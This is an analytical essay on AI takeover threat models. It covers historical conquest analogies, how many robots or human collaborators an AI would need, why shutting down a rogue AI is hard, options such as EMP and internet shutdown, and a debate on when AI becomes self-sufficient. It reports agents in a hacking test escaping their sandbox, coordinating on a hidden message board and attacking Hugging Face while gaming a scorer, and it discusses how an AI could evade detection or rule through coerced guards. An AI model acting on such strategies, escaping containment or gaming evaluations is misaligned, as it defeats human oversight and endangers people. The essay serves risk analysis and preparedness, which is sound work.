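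Kokotajlo himself says that the conquests succeeded in large part through diplomacy, so this doesn't count against him. He suggests that an AI takeover might look more like a war between two groups of people, one with AI advisers, than a war between people and robots. If the advised side won, the advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who didn't. Better software for drones, missile defence, intelligence and propaganda might be enough to win, without any new kind of weapon.

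*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay, lists some of the assumptions behind this comparison. There would have to be several AI systems with different interests, none of them far ahead of the rest, and some would have to expect their position to weaken. An AI that expected this might gamble on a small force, as Cortés did when his own superiors were trying to arrest him.

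But all three commanders had bodies, and Pizarro's plan depended on armed men who could seize the emperor and guard the door. The Spanish later betrayed their native allies and broke their treaties, but they still had their own soldiers when the allies found out. An AI that relied entirely on human allies would have no such protection if they turned on it.

Human rulers have a milder version of this problem, since no dictator is stronger than all his bodyguards together. He stays in power because each guard expects the others to obey and expects to be punished if he refuses alone. An AI could rule the same way if it could watch the guards and reward or punish them. But such a regime could fall quickly if enough guards refused at once, and the AI, unlike a human ruler, could not pick up a weapon or run away.

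### Keeping what you have taken

The conquest of Peru shows that gaining control of a country can take much longer than capturing its ruler. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months of arriving, but the Spanish did not complete their control of the region until 1572. For much of that time they governed through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and started a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he could not retake the capital.

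In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant suspected that a newly conquered region costs more than it brings in for about a generation, because the conqueror has to leave troops there. Kokotajlo replied that conquered people often become troops themselves. Another participant said the Spanish kept the cost down in Mexico by leaving most local rulers in place and taking over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They also treated some groups, such as the Tlaxcalans, better in return for help with governing. Direct control took far longer to establish, and the same participant said the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

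Military planners often assume that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, controlling the world's 8 billion people would take 160 million. If local people made up 98 per cent of this force, as they did in Cortés's army, the occupier would need about 3 million of its own. The estimate is rough, because the 98 per cent figure comes from an army on the attack and a population that did not resist would need fewer guards. Even so, the number of machines an AI needed would depend mainly on how many people were willing to work for it.

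### What robots would add

Robots would add little to an AI's threat against a government. A government deciding whether to give in would care about the damage the AI could do and its own ability to prevent it, and the AI would not need ground robots to damage a power grid or a city. Ground robots would mainly help by making it credible that the AI could occupy the territory afterwards, as the German army did in the Netherlands.

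Robots would make more difference to an occupation, because they could replace the loyal minority the Spanish brought with them. A robot guard has no relatives in the town it polices and can't join a strike. A few million machines might be enough to protect the AI's key sites and punish human guards who refused orders, while people did most of the everyday work of government. The AI might not have to build these machines itself. In a separate paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND researchers warned that millions of robots might be only a software update away from giving AI-enabled adversaries a body. The researchers also expected the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

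Robots would matter most if an AI tried to cause human extinction. If 800,000 people survived a catastrophe and a few thousand were enough to revive the species, the AI would have to find more than 99 per cent of the survivors. They would be in the places hardest to reach, and many would be hiding. Its machines would have to cross rough country, search buildings and keep going for years, while other machines did the repair work that people do now. An AI that already ruled people could have them build these machines and, as the Observatory argued, would be in no hurry.

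## Could people switch off or destroy the machines an AI runs on?

People would not have to outfight an AI if they could turn off its computers. But "pulling the plug" involves several steps, and a failure at any of them leaves the AI running:

1. Somebody has to notice that an AI system is doing something dangerous.
2. They have to attribute the harm to the right source, since a cyberattack by an AI can look like one by a hostile state.
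3. They have to locate the machines the AI is running on.
4. Somebody with the authority to order a shutdown has to give the order.
5. Engineers, police or soldiers have to carry it out before the AI moves elsewhere.
6. Everyone who relied on those machines has to bear the cost.

Governments and companies have not prepared well for the early steps. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

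Shutdown is easiest when a model runs only in its developer's data centre. The developer knows which machines hold the model, employs the people who run them and needs nobody's permission to stop it. Shutdown becomes much harder once somebody, or the AI itself, has copied the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) onto machines with many owners. Some owners won't know they have a copy. Others may live in countries whose governments refuse to help, or may want to keep a useful program. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

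Finding every copy of an AI could be nearly impossible. Suppose there are copies on 1,000 machines and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, and on average they would miss ten.

People may not need to find every copy of an AI to stop an attack by it. The most capable models need many specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and few owners have enough of them. Ten surviving copies on stolen hardware could do far less than thousands in a large data centre, and a copy stored on an ordinary disk does nothing until something starts it. A shutdown that missed 1 per cent of the copies might therefore end an attack, though people would have to keep looking for the rest.

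### How long OpenAI took to find its own agents

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in environments it intended to be sealed off, but the agents got out onto the internet. What OpenAI did next shows how slow the early steps of a response can be. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

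| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and took the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
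| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers and began to contain them. |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. |
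| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had since discovered. |

OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June alert. Around 26 May, an internal team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

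Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent about 70,000 messages in total, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

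Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only after the 19 July alert, when its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI would probably have taken longer to do so if Hugging Face had kept quiet, or had belonged to a rival government that refused to compare evidence.

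Locating the model was also slow. OpenAI owned the machines, had the authority to stop any program on them and was treating the matter as an emergency, but it took another nine days after 20 July to find and stop the last known version. In the meantime, it also stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it.

This is weaker evidence about an AI trying to avoid shutdown. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and according to Greenblatt they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. They focused mainly on the automatic scorer. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. Its automatic review system flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' records. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, so it would probably catch a repeat sooner. An AI that understood the monitoring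 and tried to stay hidden could take longer to find than these agents did.

### Who attacked, and who gives the order?

A government would have to take the same steps with less information and more at stake. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with different participants over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each group played the senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president in a security crisis, and had two hours to recommend a response. The scenario, called Robot Insurgency, is a cyberattack and involves no robot army. The attackers interfere with vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that people already own.

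At the start of the game, the attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. By then the agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take control of factories.

The groups' preferred response depended on whom they suspected, and the options were incompatible:

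- If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

A wrong guess could therefore do more harm than a delay. If the United States sent forces towards Taiwan because it blamed China for an AI's attack, it would alienate a government whose help it needed to shut the AI down, and might start a war. The AI would not have to frame China, because American officials would already consider China a suspect.

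The groups found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But participants in all four runs questioned whether the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale. They wanted to know which systems were in use, which were most vulnerable and how to turn off the riskiest ones without turning off everything. Officials would need help from the private companies that own and run most of these systems, and from foreign firms that might have made some of the robots.

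Participants also wanted plans for cooperating with other governments and a private line to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI. In two of the runs, they disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet systems officials would use to give orders.

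Many participants in the RAND exercise doubted that current capabilities would be enough, and thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had already spread so far. Their views are informed opinion about a scenario that RAND designed to be severe, and nobody tested whether a particular factory or power station could be disconnected in time. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. The exercise is most useful for showing what participants looked for and could not find, such as an inventory of the machines and a plan for shutting them down.

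### How exposed are data centres?

Destroying a known data centre is much simpler, because it is large and doesn't move. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing on a very large scale.

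Amazon divides each cloud region into separate groups of data centres, called "availability zones", so that one zone can fail while the others keep working. Its region in the Emirates had three zones, and drone strikes knocked two offline. Kahn (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking and payments. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports Amazon's warning that the physical damage would make recovery slow.

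Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* reports that, during the same episode, a fire forced the authorities to cut the electricity to a cluster of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates. Amazon expected restoration to take at least a day. So officials have already switched off several large data centres at once, although they were responding to a fire and nothing in the buildings was trying to stop them.

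Deliberately cutting the power might not stop an AI quickly, because large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more. People would also have to disable the generators or block fuel deliveries. If they controlled the site, they could easily cut the power and disable the generators. If armed guards kept them out, they could still attack the power lines and substations outside, then wait for the fuel to run out.

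Internet traffic is concentrated too. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic in 2016 went through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. That figure is ten years old, and where traffic passes is weak evidence of where AI models run. But like the loss of two zones out of three in the Emirates, it suggests that hitting a few well-chosen sites can have effects far beyond them.

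This concentration favours people only while the AI stays in those places. The drones did not affect data that Amazon's customers had stored in other regions, and an AI with copies elsewhere would lose only some of its capacity. People also rely on the same buildings for their banks, their communications and any AI they would use to defend themselves, and a hostile AI that gained control of weapons could hit those buildings just as easily.

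### Three options of last resort

Vermeer, who also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, considered a much harder case in his RAND paper. He assumed an AI that has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world, poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and might be able to function without human maintainers. He looked for methods that the United States could conceivably use alone, at short notice and worldwide. He therefore left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. He also left out strikes on power stations and computing sites because he thought they would be hard to carry out globally.

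#### Nuclear explosions in space

The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. Its electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it.

But buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field strength to about a tenth, and Vermeer notes that the construction of large computing facilities may protect them especially well. The power grid would probably suffer more than the chips, because long cables pick up more energy. Damage to the grid might still deprive an AI of electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a warhead.

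Covering a large area would also take many warheads. A single explosion produces a field above 75 per cent of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and a more powerful bomb doesn't help much because the field stops growing. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. As an extreme example, he calculated what it would take to cover a tenth of the world's land:

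- 10% of 150 million km² = 15 million km²
- 15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions

The explosions would have to happen one after another, with gaps of unknown length for the atmosphere to recover. They would look exactly like an American first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Even if no one retaliated, people would have crippled their own electricity, communications and computers, which they might need against whatever was left of the AI. Vermeer concluded that the pulse may not be viable. Where officials know which sites to target, he thought cutting the power would be better.

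#### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to keep the AI from copying itself to new machines and separate copies from coordinating. Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet.

The first uses the routing system through which networks share which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The United States would need to control almost all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.

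The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looked more manageable to Vermeer. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top level of the directory. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would take about a day to fail if the root servers were switched off. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and use them directly, so it would need the names much less than people do.

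The last method is to physically disable the internet's infrastructure. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thought that disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. He judged a complete physical shutdown infeasible.

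Any of these methods could severely damage finance, public safety, traffic control and the industrial systems that run over the internet. None would remove the AI from machines it was already running on. People would then have to find those machines and organise the search without the internet.

#### Sending software after software

Vermeer's third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one, and he described two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power to keep it from the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either would probably do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options, but both would break into other people's computers. The vermin might be hard to remove afterwards, and the rogue AI could exploit a built-in off switch.

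A hunter/killer with strict limits on its behaviour might lose to an opponent that has none, but removing those limits might leave people with two rogue AIs. Vermeer saw one important advantage for the defenders, who could give their program entire data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power. He thought specialised AI was more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

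He suggested combining the methods, with the pulse as a last resort, but concluded that existing tools may not be effective. He considered it more important to plan with other countries in advance and to prevent the situation from arising.

That conclusion is convincing for the case Vermeer chose, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. If governments acted together, they could disconnect the large data centres one by one, without having to seize foreign network companies or fire warheads over other countries. If the AI still depended on people to repair its machines, the copies that escaped would lose hardware over time. The paper gives no reason to think that people would fail to stop a model that was still inside its developer's buildings.

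### Would anyone accept the cost?

People might still rely on AI so heavily that nobody would be willing to order a shutdown. The attacks in the Gulf are a small example of the harm a shutdown could do, since losing two zones of one company's cloud interrupted banking. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise also worried about the side effects of their emergency measures and asked for more analysis of them.

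Whether a shutdown is worth its cost depends partly on how sure officials are of the danger. Ignoring everything else, it is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is genuine, multiplied by the loss a shutdown would prevent, is greater than the cost of the shutdown. For example, if a disaster would cost $5 trillion and a shutdown $50 billion, officials should act once they think the warning is more than 1 per cent likely to be genuine. If heavier reliance on AI raises the cost of a shutdown to $500 billion, that threshold rises to 10 per cent.

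So people could still shut down an AI they rely on, but it could misbehave more before anybody acted. An AI following the patient strategy that Karnofsky described would benefit from this without doing anything hostile, because its customers' growing reliance would make a shutdown more disruptive.

Governments have accepted severe disruption when a danger was plain. On 11 September 2001, the American authorities ordered all civilian aircraft over the country to land before they knew how many planes the terrorists had hijacked, and more than 4,000 landed within a few hours. Air traffic controllers knew where the aircraft were and could speak directly to each pilot, and everyone had seen the attacks on television. The players in RAND's exercise could also see damage, but they had no comparable list of machines and no such direct contact with the operators.

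OpenAI's experience suggests that a low cost doesn't guarantee that people will act either. Stopping one test on 27 June would have cost the company very little, but the staff on call let it continue. They had linked the alert to that test but did not think the activity was serious enough to stop it. Economic reliance on AI can't explain that decision. People who are used to AI systems behaving oddly may dismiss a real warning, especially if most earlier ones were false alarms.

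Officials can also choose a smaller shutdown. A company that suspects one model can switch its customers to an older version or a competitor's product, provided the replacement does not share the fault. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no outside customers, so OpenAI could stop it without interrupting anyone else's work. Stopping a model that ran payment systems and hospital records would disrupt banks and hospitals unless they had kept a way to work without it. Participants in the exercise asked for such backups in finance, food and health care. The longer these backups could last, the easier it would be to act on an uncertain warning.

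## How long will AI systems need people to keep them running?

Even if nobody ordered a shutdown, today's AI systems would soon stop if people no longer looked after them. Power stations need fuel and operators, cooling systems break down, and chips wear out. How well this need for upkeep protects people depends on how long AI systems rely on humans to provide it and on what an AI could do in the meantime.

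### What an AI would have to do for itself

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for when AI systems stop depending on people. AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems, together with the machines that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She wanted a concrete alternative to "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that some people apply it to existing models.

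At first, robots would need to maintain the existing power supply and the buildings that house the chips. For a while, the AI systems could multiply by rewriting their software so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. After that, as Cotra explained in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines (which print the patterns using light), and build new data centres and power stations to run them. They would also have to build and repair the robots that did this work. In the long run, they would need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

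To keep running without people, AI systems would have to make many chips, because old ones fail. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, at about five to seven years. If an AI population ran on a million chips that each lasted six years, it would have to make about 167,000 a year to replace the ones that failed.

AI self-sufficiency depends on how AI is deployed as well as how capable it is. Cotra gives the example of an AI that knows exactly how to run a power station but still loses its electricity, because people had kept that job for themselves and there were no robots on the site. Cotra adds that the AI might find some creative way out. People could therefore postpone AI self-sufficiency by choosing to do certain jobs themselves, however capable AI became.

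Cotra doubts that AI systems will need people for long. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, because production would be faster and cheaper. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay this by a couple of years at most. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests about ten years as a rough middle estimate for a new AI capability to spread through the economy. The personal computer took about 20 years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. The same essay notes that AI could help to organise its own adoption, which would shorten the delay. Cotra's lower estimate is easier to believe for AI companies than for mines and electricity grids, whose owners are less eager to adopt new technology and have more regulators to satisfy.

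### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated the question in Asterisk magazine in June 2026. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, and in January she had written that it might come within five. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

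Lee called his view a strong intuition from writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Six years earlier he had visited George Mason University to see robots made by Starship, which are wheeled boxes that carry lunch to people at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, though he suspected thin profits and the cost of making the robots reliable and repairing them. He also thought that even after somebody built a humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce enough cheap, durable ones.

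Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical and software work at the same time, and that AI will become far more intelligent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that by the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely. Such systems could have human workers build robots for them. Perhaps a year or two later, she said, they might control enough machinery to run chip factories, make repairs and gather raw materials without people, although she was very unsure how hard this would be.

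A year or two is little time to build factories. According to Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months. If people first had to build factories for the robots, and the robots then had to build factories for the chips, the two rounds would take more than four years at that pace. Better planning and round-the-clock robot labour might shorten that time, and the AI systems could take over many existing factories instead. Cotra's ten-year forecast leaves room for such delays, but her faster estimate requires most of the factories to be built or under construction before the expert-level systems arrive.

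Starship is also a poor guide to the most valuable parts of the AI supply chain. Delivering lunch earns very little, so a robot that does it badly is hardly worth repairing. A company that could make more AI chips would earn enormous sums and could afford expensive, unreliable machines. Lee's experience is better evidence about the ordinary work that chip factories also depend on, such as transport and building maintenance.

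### What chip workers know

Lee's strongest example is the chip factory, or fab. He imagined that every semiconductor worker disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might then need decades to restart the fabs, because much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge, which people acquire on the job and never fully write down. He said that thousands of people in Taiwan know things as specific as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

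Cotra answered that companies would find it profitable to automate this work, so they would train AI systems on it while the human experts were still there, rewarding the systems for good results. Cotra also said that a sufficiently intelligent system might manage without that training, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that automation would be so profitable. A fab that replaced its staff would save a few thousand salaries, but it might not make chips any faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to open fabs in the United States. Cotra added that AI companies were already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, and that the main benefit of automation would be the ability to build more fabs. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable,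 but he suspected that fabs had already automated most of their routine tasks and that the remaining workers were there to fix machines. He said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

Lee's thought experiment is a good reason to think an AI could not easily recover this knowledge after the experts had gone, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard the knowledge would be to collect while they are still working. If technicians routinely ask an AI about each fault and tell it what worked, they will gradually record knowledge that nobody had written down.

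The incentive to do this is weaker further from the fab. Collier pointed out that chip-making draws on thousands of products from the wider economy, and hardly anyone would train an AI specially to make an obscure valve or chemical. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. She compares it with office work. Programmers wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from one broad set of training material. If robots learn physical skills together in the same way, the long list of obscure jobs is a much smaller obstacle, but if engineers have to automate those jobs one by one, Lee's 50 years looks more reasonable than Cotra's ten.

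### The last one per cent

AI systems might need only a few people, with little expertise, long before they could do without people entirely. Cotra suggested that an AI population might rely on a thousand people doing unskilled physical work on its instructions, while millions of robots did the rest. Lee agreed that a stage like this would come well before full self-sufficiency, but he thought the AI would need tens of millions of people. When Cotra asked whether the number might fall to thousands, Lee said no. He was later less definite, saying it could be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions.

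His reason was that the jobs robots can't finish are scattered across the world, at mines and logging sites and along cable routes. Suppose robots did 99 per cent of the work that 50 million people do now. The remaining work would take 500,000 people if it were all in one place. But if it were spread over two million sites that each needed somebody on call, it would take at least two million people, most of them idle most of the time.

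An AI could reduce that number by moving workers around, sending broken parts to a central workshop or accepting longer delays. It could also do without many products of the whole civilisation Lee was thinking of, because AI systems have no use for things like clothes or restaurants. The human workers would still need these things, and tens of millions of them would also need farmers, doctors and builders. Each worker the AI no longer needed would reduce the need for this support work, so the number of people it needs would probably fall faster than the number of jobs that robots can't do.

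The risk of takeover depends heavily on how many people an AI needs to keep it running. An AI that needs tens of millions of scattered workers has to control a large part of the world economy or stay on good terms with the people in it. Cotra said that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough, and many cults have had more members than that.

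Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people for today's AI systems is a guess, and she would like somebody to map the whole production chain to find the real number. The map would include what people and robots each do, and how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. She would then track the number of people needed over time, counting any kind of automation that reduced it. Lee would pay more attention to humanoid robots. If robotics advanced rapidly without many humanoids, he would take that as a sign that specialised machines still left people an essential part of the work.

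### Growing machines instead of building them

Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without many robots. Very intelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and laboratory robots in biological research that might produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagined that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen and able to reproduce within hours.

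Such machines would need no quartz mines or fabs, and their numbers could grow extremely fast. Suppose one weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and doubled every two hours. If it never ran short of materials:

- 1 tonne ÷ 10⁻¹² grams = 10⁶ ÷ 10⁻¹² = 10¹⁸ machines
- 10¹⁸ ≈ 2⁶⁰, so 60 doublings
- 60 × 2 hours = 120 hours, or five days

No factory grows like that, so all the arithmetic about construction times and robot numbers would stop mattering.

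Lee replied that people can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but are nowhere near building a bird, with its energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. Conventional manufacturing also has no equivalent to the way cells repair themselves or a cut finger heals. He accepted that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually, but thought it might take decades.

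Lee had made a fuller case in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares describe trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood" and guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life. Lee saw a tension between this guess and their argument that engineers grow AI models instead of designing them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict in detail what such a process will produce. Lee thinks that is true of living things as well, so an AI would have to test its designs with real experiments, which are slow and often fail.

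Bacteria show that self-copying machines made of common materials are possible, but they don't run AI models, and nobody knows how to make them do so. Having to run experiments would certainly slow an AI down, but it is harder to say by how much, because microbes breed quickly and a laboratory can test thousands of variants at once. Cotra claimed only that she could not assign this route a very low probability, and Lee's objections don't show that she should assign it one.

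The research would also start in human laboratories. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that people could defend themselves by shutting down the laboratories that make DNA to order. That would work only if people understood what was happening before the machines could copy themselves.

### Does dependence keep people safe?

Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that the AI would be doomed too, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make new chips. It argued that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would not kill everyone until it was sure it could manage without people. AI Impacts accepted that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but argued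 that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

The AI might keep running for years without people. If one chip in six failed each year and it could not make more, about 16 per cent would still be working after ten years, and it might salvage others from warehouses and abandoned offices. Electricity is the more urgent problem, because the grid would probably fail within days or weeks without human operators. The AI would need sites with their own solar panels, and enough robots to maintain them while it learned to make everything else. It might succeed, but its survival would depend on skills it had never used, and it could choose to wait instead.

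AI Impacts also argued that people would notice the preparations. To be sure of its skills, an AI would have to practise making chips and running a grid, which is much harder to hide than a bad intention. But if Cotra is right about the incentives, companies will ask AI systems to do these things anyway, so people would see the practice and not find it suspicious.

On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* suggests that an AI could rely on human infrastructure for as long as necessary and use it to build its own. For instance, it could use existing robots to build better robot factories. On this view, dependence on people delays an attack and gives the AI a reason to behave well until it is ready.

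An AI's need for human labour would not protect everybody equally. If it needed 50 million workers, they would make up about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Adding their families and the people who fed them would raise the figure, but the total might still be a small minority, and the need for labour would give the AI no reason to spare anyone else.

A group can rule people it depends on. The citizens of ancient Sparta would have starved without the helots, an unfree population that farmed for them and greatly outnumbered them. The Spartans became full-time soldiers to control the helots, and kept them down for about three centuries. The blog post *The Silicon Leash* argues that neither AI nor humans can safely turn on the other, because AI can't escape its need for a few irreplaceable chip-making firms, factories that cost $20 billion to $40 billion, and tacit knowledge. But an AI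 would not need to end that dependence if it took control of those firms and kept their employees at work.

Even when a ruler needs its workers, they can bargain only if they can strike together and the strike would take effect soon enough to matter. A strike at chip factories would barely affect an AI for years, because its existing chips would keep running. Power-station workers could hurt it within hours, or within days if it had generators, but they would also cut off power to hospitals and their own homes. An AI that could read the workers' messages might identify the organisers before the strike began. But an AI without a body would have to find people willing to put down a revolt, whereas the Spartans could send soldiers against the helots.

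Some people treat self-sufficiency as a prerequisite for any takeover that lasts, but an AI could become self-sufficient after taking power, by ordering people to build the robots. An AI that hoped to rule for centuries would want to do this, because a regime that relies on human labour is exposed to strikes and sabotage every day. Planned Obsolescence makes only the narrower claim that AI must be self-sufficient before it kills every last person. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did important physical work.

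Self-sufficiency would not guarantee a takeover either. It means AI systems could survive if people vanished, which is much easier than surviving while people try to destroy them. A barely self-sufficient AI population might have just enough robots to run its power stations and none to defend them.

### When people could no longer help

Cotra has described a later stage at which she thinks people would have no chance. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, she measured automation by what would happen to output in an industry if all the people left it. She named three thresholds:

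- *Adequacy*: the machines still produce something, however slowly.
- *Parity*: removing the AI systems would slow the industry down more than removing all the people.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached even adequacy, because the machines still need farmers to run them. Modern farmers would probably lose well over 90 per cent of their yields without machinery, but without farmers there would be no yields at all. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person who partners a chess computer can avoid losing only by agreeing to every move it suggests, and so contributes nothing.

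Cotra applied the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, the companies that equip the fabs, and power plants. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data than today's models need. Moving production through the same stages would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

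Adequacy, the point at which machines can only just keep an industry going without people, will be hard to spot. Nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could barely run it, so nobody would see them do it. Cotra likewise expects a period when it's unclear whether AI is self-sufficient, because people still do odd jobs and nobody knows how much those jobs matter.

Cotra's argument about takeover concerns the last stage, supremacy in AI production, which requires AI systems and robots to be better than people at an extremely wide range of physical and scientific work. She infers that they would also be better at any physical contest with a clear result, whether the aim was to launch a rocket, mine an ore or blow something up, and that people who tried to help would only hinder them. War is a contest of this kind, so she expects every country to rely on a fully automated military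 by then. She concludes that seizing power would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to do it.

This conclusion depends largely on who commands the machines. A person adds nothing to a chess computer's play but can still unplug it. People would lose that ability only if the machines guarding the plug obeyed the AI. Cotra's argument also assumes that AI systems would act together. If some stayed loyal to people, the human side could win even if people contributed nothing to the fighting.

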